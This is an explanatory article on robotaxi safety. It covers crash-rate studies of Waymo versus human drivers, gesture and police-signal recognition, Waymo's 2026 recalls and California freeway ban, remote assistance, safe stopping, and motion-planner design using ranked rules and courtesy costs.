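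In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a Waymo team (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate of front-to-rear injury crashes was 28% lower for Waymo's cars than for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 56% lower to 12% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars hit others less often than expected but were hit slightly more often, and in Phoenix that increase was statistically significant. By contrast, the rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

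The second study, *Rise of the machines* (2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They excluded 78% as too minor. In the remaining two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymo's vehicles were struck 13 times and struck the other vehicle twice. At the human rate, they would have been struck about 22 times.

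The 40% reduction in struck crashes is based on 13 events. Its confidence interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so it just includes no difference. The 91% reduction in striking crashes is based on only two events, but its interval runs from 63% to 98% lower, which clearly excludes no difference.

Jang avoids the need for mileage, which few companies publish, by comparing the two roles within the same type of crash. When two human-driven cars collide front to rear, one strikes and the other is struck, so the ratio across all human drivers is 1. Automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck, and the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.05 to 0.23. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval of 0 to 0.45 is too wide to show much about other companies beyond the fact that their vehicles were also struck more often than they struck others.

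This ratio would fall if automated vehicles rarely ran into others, but also if their sudden braking led more drivers to run into them. Jang checked for the second possibility by looking at how often the automated vehicle was stationary in rear-end crashes. It was stationary in 52% of them, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles, so there was no sign that automated vehicles were stationary unusually often. This is weak evidence against the second possibility, because a car that brakes abruptly may be hit while it is still slowing down.

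### Why the results for struck vehicles disagree

In all three studies, automated vehicles seldom ran into the car ahead. The studies differ on how often other drivers ran into them, partly because they use different definitions of a crash.

Suppose a driver bumps a stopped Waymo at 5 mph, a passenger complains of a sore neck, and everyone drives away. Kusano and colleagues would count this as an injury crash. Teoh and colleagues would probably exclude it, because they judged that a complaint of pain was unlikely to lead to a police report if the person then left the scene. Minor bumps like this are common among crashes in which an automated vehicle is struck. The automated vehicle was stationary beforehand in 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues read, and they considered only 14% of those 429 serious enough to report.

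The studies also calculate human crash rates differently. Drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, and Waymo's team raises the human injury rate to allow for this. It also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment. Their San Francisco comparison includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, although Waymo drove mostly in the city at the time.

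Both rate studies count crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two human-driven cars each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. An automated vehicle that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but would look twice as bad if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles. The distinction also matters for front-to-rear crashes, since only one of the two cars was struck.

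Waymo's more recent figures do not separate the two roles, but applying Jang's ratio to its 88 front-to-rear crashes suggests that its cars were struck in roughly 79 and hit another vehicle in about 9. If human-driven cars were the struck vehicle in half of their 169 involvements, the comparable number struck is about 85. On this estimate, other drivers hit Waymo's cars about as often as they hit human-driven ones, and nearly all of the 48% reduction comes from Waymo's cars hitting others less. The ratio comes from earlier years and a different mix of companies and crashes, so an error of 10 or 15% in either direction would not be surprising.

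About half of the Waymo vehicles in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis had nobody on board. When someone hits an empty car from behind, nobody in it can be hurt, so the injury count misses some crashes that would have counted if a person had been driving. This makes the rate at which Waymo vehicles are struck look lower than it is.

The average driver's struck rate is also a somewhat lenient standard for an automated vehicle. Human drivers who look at their phones notice a queue late, brake hard and are more likely to be hit from behind. A vehicle that always watches the road should have fewer such crashes. If it is hit just as often as the average driver, something may be cancelling that advantage. One possible cause, among several, is that the drivers behind misread the vehicle.

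### Good braking also leads to rear-end crashes

One alternative explanation is that automated vehicles brake quickly when they should. Other vehicles hit ordinary cars from behind 20% more often when those cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a crash ahead is imminent. The drivers behind have no unfamiliar behaviour to interpret, because a human drives the car in front in the usual way until it brakes, often for a good reason.

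When a car brakes harder, the driver behind can need a much larger gap to avoid hitting it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.4 seconds to start braking, the same delay as in the simulated run that Schumann and colleagues described, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs a gap of only about 5 metres. If the car in front also brakes at 7, the gap has to be about 19 metres. A driver following one second behind has 14 metres, which is enough for the gentle stop but not for the hard one.

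Now suppose that the car in front brakes gently, but the driver behind had misread an earlier movement as a sign that it was about to speed up, and needs 2.5 seconds to react. The driver then needs a gap of about 16 metres, and at 14 metres hits the car. Only this second crash comes from a misread signal, but a crash report would describe both in much the same way, saying that the automated vehicle slowed and the vehicle behind hit its rear bumper.

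To tell them apart, an investigator would need to know the braking rate, the following distance, the striking driver's reaction time and what that driver had expected. The automated vehicle's sensors can supply the first three, but not the driver's expectations.

### What company crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles on public roads. The federal database has fields for details such as speed, damage, injury and what each vehicle was doing beforehand, but none for a failure of communication. Any sign that someone misread a signal has to come from the narrative, a free-text description written by the company.

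In one crash report filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order, Waymo describes a car that crept forward at the exit of a shopping centre. Waymo's software predicted that the car would yield, but it accelerated into the robotaxi's side as the robotaxi drove past. Only the report's written narrative reveals this misreading, because the database's fixed fields don't capture it. Waymo knew what its software had predicted and chose to include it. When a person misreads the vehicle, the company usually doesn't know what the person was thinking, so narratives are likely to miss these misreadings even when the company is completely open.

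Some evidence suggests that the wording of the narratives affects conclusions. Jang told a language model to read them and decide whether the automated vehicle was the striking party, going by the points of contact and ignoring blame. According to the separate fields that record which parts of the vehicles touched, it was the striking party in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Narratives also leave out plain facts. In at least 237 of the 512 crashes where another field named a police agency, the narrative did not mention police involvement.

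Teoh and colleagues read crash reports and judged whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor to each crash. Among 53 reportable front-to-rear crashes across all companies, it was the striking vehicle in 3 and at least possibly the main contributor in 7. Some or all of those 3 may be among the 7, so they thought the automated vehicle's behaviour might be mainly responsible for 4 to 7 of the 50 crashes in which it was hit from behind (8 to 14%). A sudden, unnecessary stop could put a crash in this group, whether or not the driver behind had misread anything.

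### How large the share could be

For human drivers, the American survey supports a rough range for *m*, the share of collisions that would not have happened without a misread signal. False assumptions alone account for 4.5%. Adding misjudged gaps gives 7.7%, and adding unspecified decision errors (6.2%) and unspecified driver errors (7.9%) brings the total to about 22%. The true figure could be below 4.5%, since some false assumptions involve no signal, or above 22% if misreadings often lead to crashes recorded under a different critical reason. It seems most likely to be between a few per cent and 10%, and higher for collisions between vehicles.

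The range for automated vehicles is wider. Teoh and colleagues' results are compatible with no extra crashes in which the automated vehicle was struck. Kusano and colleagues' data show 8 extra crashes in 56.7 million miles, or 0.14 per million miles. Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes is 0.67 per million miles, so if misreading caused all the extra crashes, it would account for about a fifth of the total.

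A broader count also includes every injury crash that Waymo lists at junctions, in sideways contact between vehicles, or with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. There were 51 of these by June 2026, 28% of the total. Together with the extra struck crashes, they bring the share to about half. Many of the 51 must have had nothing to do with misread signals, because somebody ran a red light or was speeding, for instance. The share is still not a strict maximum, since ordinary rear-end crashes can also involve misreadings.

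This evidence is consistent with *m* being 10%, but also with 3% or 20%. At 10%, if etiquette prevented half of the collisions from misread signals and caused no new ones, Waymo's cars would have about one fewer injury crash for every 30 million miles they drive.

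## How automated vehicles read gestures and human traffic direction

Some collisions begin when an automated vehicle's software misreads a person. The software usually has to interpret how someone walks, cycles or drives. Gestures matter most when an officer or road worker is directing traffic, because their signals can override traffic lights and lane markings.

### From sensor to decision

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of an automated vehicle as a sequence of four stages. Perception software finds and identifies objects in data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Prediction software estimates where each object will go. Planning software chooses the car's path, and control software steers, accelerates and brakes. The system can fail to account for a gesture at any of the first three stages.

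The first difficulty is that gestures look small from a distance. In an image from a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a hand 10 centimetres wide covers about five pixels at 40 metres, and a nod that lowers the head by 4 centimetres moves it by about two. At 10 metres, the hand covers about 18 pixels and the nod moves the head by about 7. Cameras with a narrower view do better at a distance, but a nod is always much harder to detect than an outstretched arm.

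Next, the software estimates the person's pose, often as a set of points at the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints. Without points on the fingers, the pose shows that an arm is up but not which way the palm is facing. A single frame from the middle of a friendly wave can look like a raised palm that means "stop", so the software has to follow the hand over several frames. It also needs the direction of the head or body to work out who the gesture is for, because a wave may be meant for another car waiting in line.

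The prediction stage typically assigns probabilities to several paths a person might take. For a woman at the kerb, it might give 60% to staying there, 30% to crossing now and 10% to walking along the pavement. If she waves the car on, the probability that she will cross should fall sharply. But predicted paths work badly for a police officer directing traffic from the middle of a junction, who will stand in the same place whether the gesture means "stop" or "go". If the planner receives only predicted paths, it doesn't receive the officer's command, even if the perception software recognised it correctly.

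Finally, the planner has to decide whether to act. Let *p* be the probability of a collision if the car goes now, *C* the harm from a collision and *W* the cost of waiting a little longer. If waiting is safe, the car should go only when

*p* × *C* < *W*.

If the designers rate a collision as 10,000 times worse than a few seconds' delay, *p* has to be below 0.01%. An unclear wave isn't enough evidence of that by itself, so a well-designed car may recognise the wave and still wait until it sees that the road is clear. In the footage Brown's group studied, a driverless car stopped beside a waving family. Its processing of the wave could have failed at any of these stages.

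Some newer systems use a single network trained to turn sensor data into a path, so developers don't have to define in advance what counts as a wave. The network still has to learn from examples, and Tandon and colleagues point out that rare scenes are poorly represented in driving data.

### How context decides what a wave means

A person who raises a forearm and moves the hand from side to side could be greeting a friend, telling the car to go or telling it to stop. The table works through two invented cases of this movement. In the first, a man in ordinary clothes stands outside a café. In the second, someone in a high-visibility jacket stands in a junction, facing the car. For each meaning, the "fit" column gives the probability that a person who intended it would move this way.

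| Meaning | Fit | Café: before the wave | Café: after | Junction: before the wave | Junction: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 0.5 | 80% | 88% | 2% | 4% |
| "Go" | 0.3 | 15% | 10% | 49% | 58% |
| "Stop" | 0.2 | 5% | 2% | 49% | 38% |

Each "after" figure is the fit multiplied by the probability before the wave, divided by the sum of those products for all three meanings. Outside the café, the car can safely treat the wave as a greeting. In the junction, the person's jacket and position almost rule out a greeting, but they barely help the car tell whether the wave means stop or go. The car should look for more evidence, such as whether the cross traffic has stopped or the car in the next lane has started to move. Human drivers do much the same, and they also use the uniforms, flashing lights and barricades that Tandon and colleagues list.

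### Tests of gesture recognition

One way to supply this context is a vision-language model, which takes in images or video and answers in words. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, 2025) tested several models, none trained on the task, on pilot datasets of traffic gestures, each with a written description of the person's body position and gesture. The models' F1 scores for classifying gestures ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the expert baseline. F1 combines how often a model's labels are right with how many of the true gestures it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The models' written descriptions also matched the experts' poorly, with an average similarity below 0.59.

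The expert score suggests that many of these gestures are hard even for people to classify. The models date from early 2025 or before, and general models have improved greatly since then, so current ones would probably score higher. In 2026, however, Tandon and colleagues still considered such models weak at interpreting pedestrians' gestures.

Dedicated recognisers score far higher, but on a narrower task. Tandon and colleagues cite a network trained on traffic controllers' gestures that was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. At 50 km/h a car travels nearly 9 metres in that time, which is acceptable if the officer is visible from far enough away. But the network chose from a small set of standard gestures under controlled conditions, so its accuracy is not comparable with Bossen's scores. Nobody has established how well it would work in smoke or heavy rain,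 or with the officer partly hidden. An error rate of about 3% would also be far too high if each error sent a car into cross traffic.

Tandon and colleagues also cite a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that some commercial robotaxis now respond to traffic police. A car can evidently recognise an officer's gesture, but it also has to keep obeying it.

### An officer who disappears from view

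On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a collision occurred after a Waymo car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software had apparently understood the signal but stopped following it when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before filing the recall.

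A similar fault around school buses had already led to a recall. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo stated that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. US drivers must generally stay stopped until the bus cancels those signals. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the software update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after the update.

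A human driver who has stopped for an officer stays stopped when a lorry passes between them. An automated vehicle can do the same if its software stores the command and keeps obeying it until the officer cancels it or has clearly left. The designer has to choose how much evidence that the officer has left is enough, because a car that stops obeying too early may drive into cross traffic, and one that obeys for too long blocks a junction where the lights are working again.

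Better gesture handling would plausibly have prevented this collision. The norm is simple enough for an engineer to write by hand, so the car wouldn't have to learn it from data.

### Closed lanes and a rolling road block

The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. The Washington Times (2026), citing a federal filing, reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones six times in April 2026, and that seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones on 18 May. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or might enter it by "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, the car could have detected the cones correctly and still entered the zone.

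Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and resumed them in late July after updating its software, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo released another update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, according to the recall notice described in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these autumn incidents.

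Also on 6 November, a Waymo car came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually while debris or a crash is cleared ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, describes being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police. The Waymo car tried to pass and briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

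The footage doesn't show how the software classified the police cars. It may have treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, or as emergency vehicles to get clear of. Either would be sensible in other situations. Hogan's reaction suggests that a driver can behave safely without knowing this custom. A general rule against passing a police car that is weaving across the lanes with its lights on would be enough.

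The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called their freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones, as three cars did on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A DMV spokesperson confirmed in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the traffic break also contributed to the order. Before freeway rides can resume, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle.

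By 17 November, Waymo had also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. At the end of the month, it was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes.

Most of these incidents involved cones and signs, so better gesture recognition would not have prevented them. Digital notices might help more. The US Department of Transportation supports a common data format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, that road authorities can use to publish lane closures and detours for software to read. But coverage is still limited, and police may start a traffic break before anyone has time to publish a notice.

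### Whose gestures count

Drivers only have to obey signals from people with legal authority to direct traffic. The British Highway Code requires them to obey police officers, traffic officers, traffic wardens and the signs of school crossing patrols. In California, drivers must also follow directions from city-appointed traffic controllers who are wearing official insignia. If a bystander waves a car through a red light, the driver must still obey the light.

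A wave from someone with authority to direct traffic also tends to be better evidence that the road is clear. An officer who waves a car through is usually holding back the cross traffic, but a bystander or a courteous driver in a stopped queue may wave without checking for it.

A vehicle could therefore stop for anybody who signals "stop", because a stranger might be warning of a fallen cable or a child behind a parked car, and an unnecessary stop on a quiet street does little harm. It would obey a signal to go through a red light only from someone it had good reason to think was authorised, and only after checking the junction itself. Under this rule, pranksters could hold up a car by raising a hand, and a car might refuse to move for a resident who was sensibly directing traffic round a crash.

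Tandon and colleagues recommend that perception software report separate confidence levels for what a gesture means and for whether the person has authority to direct traffic. Both have to be high, because a system that is right about the gesture 97% of the time and about the person's authority 95% of the time gets both right only about 92% of the time, if the errors are independent.

Even a genuine order can conflict with other limits on the car. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if police direct it onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. Since 11 November, this could happen to any driverless Waymo car that meets a diversion near a California freeway. The car could stop and ask for help, but it would then block the diversion.

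California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules on 28 April. The rules let local officials limit access to an area during an emergency by using geofencing, a digital boundary on a map, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). A geofence can keep automated vehicles away from a fire without an officer having to signal to each one, but it helps much less with a car that is already beside the fire engine.

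### Dark traffic lights and remote staff

In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Tandon and colleagues report that automated vehicles stopped abruptly and human drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo later said that its software is designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a reply.

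The 7,000 successful crossings show that the software could apply the rule, but judging its reliability would also require the number of cars that got stuck. The delays came partly from a precaution that had worked when there were fewer cars and few needed help at once.

Remote assistance means that a person advises the car while its software keeps driving, unlike teleoperation, in which the person drives the car from a distance. One robotaxi company told US lawmakers that its remote staff only advise a car when it sends a request and do not "control, steer, or drive" it. Tandon and colleagues also mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at any time. If each operator took 30 seconds to answer a request, the team could handle 140 a minute. During a power cut that produced 200 requests a minute, the queue would grow by 60 cars a minute until so many cars had stopped that new requests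 slowed.

A remote worker may be better than the software at recognising an officer or understanding an unusual diversion. But the worker sees the scene through the car's cameras, possibly after a delay, and can't help much when a gesture requires a response within a second or two. Remote workers are more useful for getting a car moving again after it has stopped safely.

### When stopping is safe

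When an automated car can't continue safely, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. To do this, it may slow down, pull over, stop and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping is often the right choice if a sensor fails or the software can't interpret a scene, because a stationary car can't drive into anybody.

Whether a stop is safe for other road users depends on where the car stops. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 104 metres from 65 mph. Drivers will usually see a robotaxi stopped in a city street from far enough away, but they may not see one in time if it has stopped in a freeway lane just beyond a bend.

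Tandon and colleagues collected public reports of automated vehicles causing trouble by stopping or by the way they handled uncertainty. In San Francisco in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a mass shooting that killed three people and put 14 in hospital, and it obstructed an ambulance crew until emergency workers moved it. Crash statistics would not include the incident because the robotaxi hit nobody, even though delaying an ambulance can be fatal.

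These reports are a selection of known failures, so they can't show how often stopping goes wrong or how many collisions it prevents. One describes an October 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). This case is a poor argument against stopping, because she would have been hurt less if the robotaxi had stayed where it was.

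A better fallback would therefore depend on the situation. If a person may be under or right beside the car, the car should stay still. If the car is blocking an ambulance and detects a clear space at the kerb, it should move there, and emergency workers need a quick way to move it if it doesn't. Learning how human drivers make room for ambulances could help the car clear the way, which would mostly prevent delays rather than collisions.

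## Writing etiquette into a driving system as rules and costs

An automated vehicle's etiquette depends on its motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. The planner generates candidate paths, scores each one and picks the best. It repeats this many times a second because other road users keep moving. Engineers can write etiquette into the planner by forbidding some paths or by changing how it scores the rest.

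Suppose a parked van blocks the lane on a two-way street, and a car is coming the other way. The planner might consider pulling out at once, waiting for the oncoming car and then pulling out, or squeezing between the van and the centre line. The simplest score is a weighted sum of costs:

*J* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

Each *c* measures something undesirable about a path, such as lost time or hard braking, and each weight *w* sets how much it matters. The driving system chooses the path with the lowest total.

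*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner from Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary. Ten times a second, it plans the next 3 seconds in 0.1-second steps. It repeatedly adjusts a path to lower the cost, rather than choosing one from a fixed list. This typically takes 28 milliseconds.

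Planning only a few seconds ahead can make a car less polite. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 42 metres in 3 seconds. The pedestrian in the first section was 70 metres away when the driver began to brake gently for her. A planner that looked only 3 seconds ahead would brake later and harder, and she would have less time to see that the car was yielding. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem with traffic law, in which a car can obey every rule within its planning horizon and still reach a point where it has to break one.

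### Hard limits

A hard limit rules out a path, however well it scores otherwise. The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*). RSS turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas.

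For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

*D* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*𝒻²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car and *v*𝒻 that of the front car, ρ is the rear car's response time, and *a* is the most it might accelerate before responding. The rear car then brakes at *b* or harder, while the front car brakes at *B* or less. The table uses a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) for both cars, a response time of 0.5 seconds, and values of 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for *a*, *b* and *B*.

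| Term | What it covers | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *v*ᵣρ | Travel at the original speed before the rear car responds | 7.5 m |
| ½*a*ρ² | Extra travel if it is accelerating at the time | 0.25 m |
| (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* | Its stopping distance with gentle braking | 32 m |
| −*v*𝒻²/2*B* | The front car's stopping distance with hard braking | −14.1 m |
| *D* | Minimum gap | 25.7 m |

The formula assumes the worst case, where the front car brakes hard while the rear car speeds up, responds late and then brakes gently. If the rear car keeps this distance and responds as required, it can't hit the front car unless the front car brakes harder than *B* or reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that cars following these rules along a lane do not collide. The proof covers only the mathematical model, so it does not rule out a collision if the car's sensors miss the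 vehicle ahead or the road is icier than the braking figures assume.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also formalise the principle that right of way is given, not taken. If a driver is stuck in a junction after their light has turned red, a car arriving on green has priority but must still stop if it has enough distance. A car must likewise brake for a pedestrian who steps out without priority, if it is far enough away. Until the pedestrian steps out, the car may assume that someone waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, and may pass at normal speed.

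Limits like these can prevent a collision even when the software has misread somebody. In 2016, Google's test car edged towards a bus because its software and test driver both expected the bus to yield. A car that followed RSS's formula for sideways distance would probably have stopped moving sideways as the bus came close, whatever its software had predicted about the bus driver. The limit could therefore have prevented the collision without a learned norm about buses.

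### How caution freezes a car

Wider safety margins make collisions less likely, but they can stop a car from driving normally. If *B* is infinite, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it could stop instantly, and the gap in the example grows from 25.7 to about 40 metres. In dense traffic, other drivers would keep moving into a gap that size, and the car would have to drop back each time. If the rear car instead commits to braking at 8 metres per second squared, the gap falls to 9.7 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set these values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and that the line between them depends on what a society accepts.

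Caution causes especially long delays when a car turns across traffic. If oncoming cars arrive at random at an average rate of *q* per second, and the turning car needs a gap of *t* seconds, its average wait is (*e*^(*qt*) − *qt* − 1)/*q* seconds. With one oncoming car every 4 seconds on average, a car that needs a 6-second gap waits about 8 seconds, one that needs a 10-second gap waits about 35 seconds, and one that needs a 15-second gap waits two and a half minutes.

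Hard limits also don't make a car take its turn. Two cars waiting at a four-way stop can both keep every safe distance by staying where they are. The planner needs something else to make it go, and engineers usually supply this through ranked rules or costs.

### Ranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving company nuTonomy ranked its rules. Each rule gives a path a number for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. The planner compares paths on the most important rule first, and uses a lower rule only to choose between paths that tie on everything above it. (The full method also lets engineers leave some rules unranked against each other.)

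The size of a violation matters because sometimes every path breaks a rule. A speed rule, for example, can count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

The next table scores four ways of dealing with the parked van, with invented figures. Safety outranks law, and law outranks courtesy.

| Path | Safety: how much too close to the van | Law: distance over the centre line | Courtesy: time others lose |
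|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.6 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Pull out at once | 0 m | 15 m | 4 s |
| Wait for the oncoming car, then pull out | 0 m | 15 m | 0 s |
| Stay behind the van | 0 m | 0 m | 300 s |

Most drivers would wait for the oncoming car and then pull out. But a planner that follows this ranking strictly will stay behind the van, because staying there breaks no safety rule or law, and the ranking treats crossing the line as worse than any amount of discourtesy. The British Highway Code avoids this problem by letting drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle when it is safe. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a rule against being blocked outranks the rule about lane boundaries. Adding the rule against being blocked just below safety makes the planner reject staying put, and the courtesy rule then makes it wait for the oncoming car before pulling out.

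If a driving system ranks law above custom, the car also can't piggyback on another car's turn at a four-way stop. This will sometimes make others wait, but it will probably cause little danger. If engineers want the car to piggyback, they have to write an exception to the legal rule that cars go in the order they arrive.

Small changes in the ranking can have serious effects. In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false data showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, when it was too late to stop. If the rules treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. If the rules put avoiding blame first, it stayed in its own lane and hit the vehicle there at a higher speed.

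NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. The company estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Engineers can start with a common set and add local rules at the bottom without changing the order of the rules above them.

Some etiquette is easy to write this way. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalises 19 driving rules, including one for acknowledging pedestrians and cyclists. If a car is moving towards a pedestrian or cyclist faster than a set speed and will soon come too close, it must slow down by at least a set amount. Slowing down can also show the person that the car is yielding.

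Engineers still have to decide how to measure each violation. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a rule about keeping clear of other vehicles can count either the worst violation on a path or the sum of all violations. Suppose one path passes a single parked car 50 cm too closely, and another passes five parked cars 20 cm too closely. The second path is better if the rule counts the worst violation, but worse if it counts the sum. Chang and colleagues found that their rankings agreed well with people's preferences between recorded paths. This is evidence about what people consider good driving, but it does not show which path leads to fewer collisions.

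### When weights replace ranks

Checking ranks one after another can take too long for a planner that has to replan ten times a second. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe a planner that approximates a ranking by giving safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency very different weights. This makes it fast, but a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a small loss of safety.

The planner squares each violation before multiplying it by its weight, so small violations add little penalty. If safety had a weight of 10,000 and comfort a weight of 1, a safety violation of 0.01 would add a penalty of 10,000 × 0.01² = 1, the same as a comfort violation of 1. The planner treats even collision avoidance as a heavily weighted penalty, and only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are absolute.

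Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the planner in simulation on 150 scenes recorded by Waymo cars and compared it with a replay of the recorded driving. Across 16 safety and traffic rules, the planner's compliance was on average only 0.04 percentage points lower, though it was weaker in some areas, such as speed limits, where it was 2.3 points lower. It also scored 10.1 points lower on two measures that reward staying close to the recorded path. This suggests that a planner can obey safety and traffic rules about as well as the recorded driver without moving in the same way. None of the planner's nine groups of rules deals specifically with courtesy.

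### Charging a car for inconvenience

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, add courtesy to the planner's score as a separate cost:

*C* = *C*(self) + λ × max(0, *C*(other) − *C*(baseline)).

*C*(self) is the car's own cost, and *C*(other) is the cost to another driver if the car follows this path. *C*(baseline) is what that driver's cost would have been in some fairer or more convenient situation, and λ sets how much their inconvenience matters. The car's total cost rises if it makes the other driver worse off than the baseline but doesn't fall if it makes them better off, so the car won't give up its turn just to do someone a favour.

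Suppose that pulling out at the parked van would delay only the oncoming driver, by 4 seconds, while waiting would delay only the car, by 5 seconds. Pulling out then has a total cost of 4λ and waiting has a total cost of 5, so the car waits if λ is above 1.25.

The choice of baseline can matter as much as λ. Sun and colleagues consider three: the automated car isn't there, it does everything it can to help, or it continues as before. They simulated a human driver who wanted to turn right while an automated car approached from the left. With the first two baselines, the automated car slowed down and let the driver go first. With the third, it went first, which counted as no additional harm because the driver would have had to wait anyway.

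In other simulations, a higher λ made the car leave a larger gap when it merged in front of someone, or merge behind them instead. The researchers then fitted the model to 100 lane changes by human drivers on a Californian motorway and tested it on another 53. Its paths were closer to the human ones when it included courtesy. Engineers could set λ by fitting it to human driving, but human drivers may not be as courteous as an automated car should be.

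None of these experiments could show whether courtesy prevents misread signals. The simulated driver always responds in the best way to what the automated car is about to do, as if they already knew its plan. The model therefore can't reproduce the mistake of a real driver who sees the car slow down, thinks it is yielding, and pulls out just as it speeds up again.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how much weight someone gives another person's payoff relative to their own. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving by expressing it as an angle θ:

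utility = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × other's payoff.

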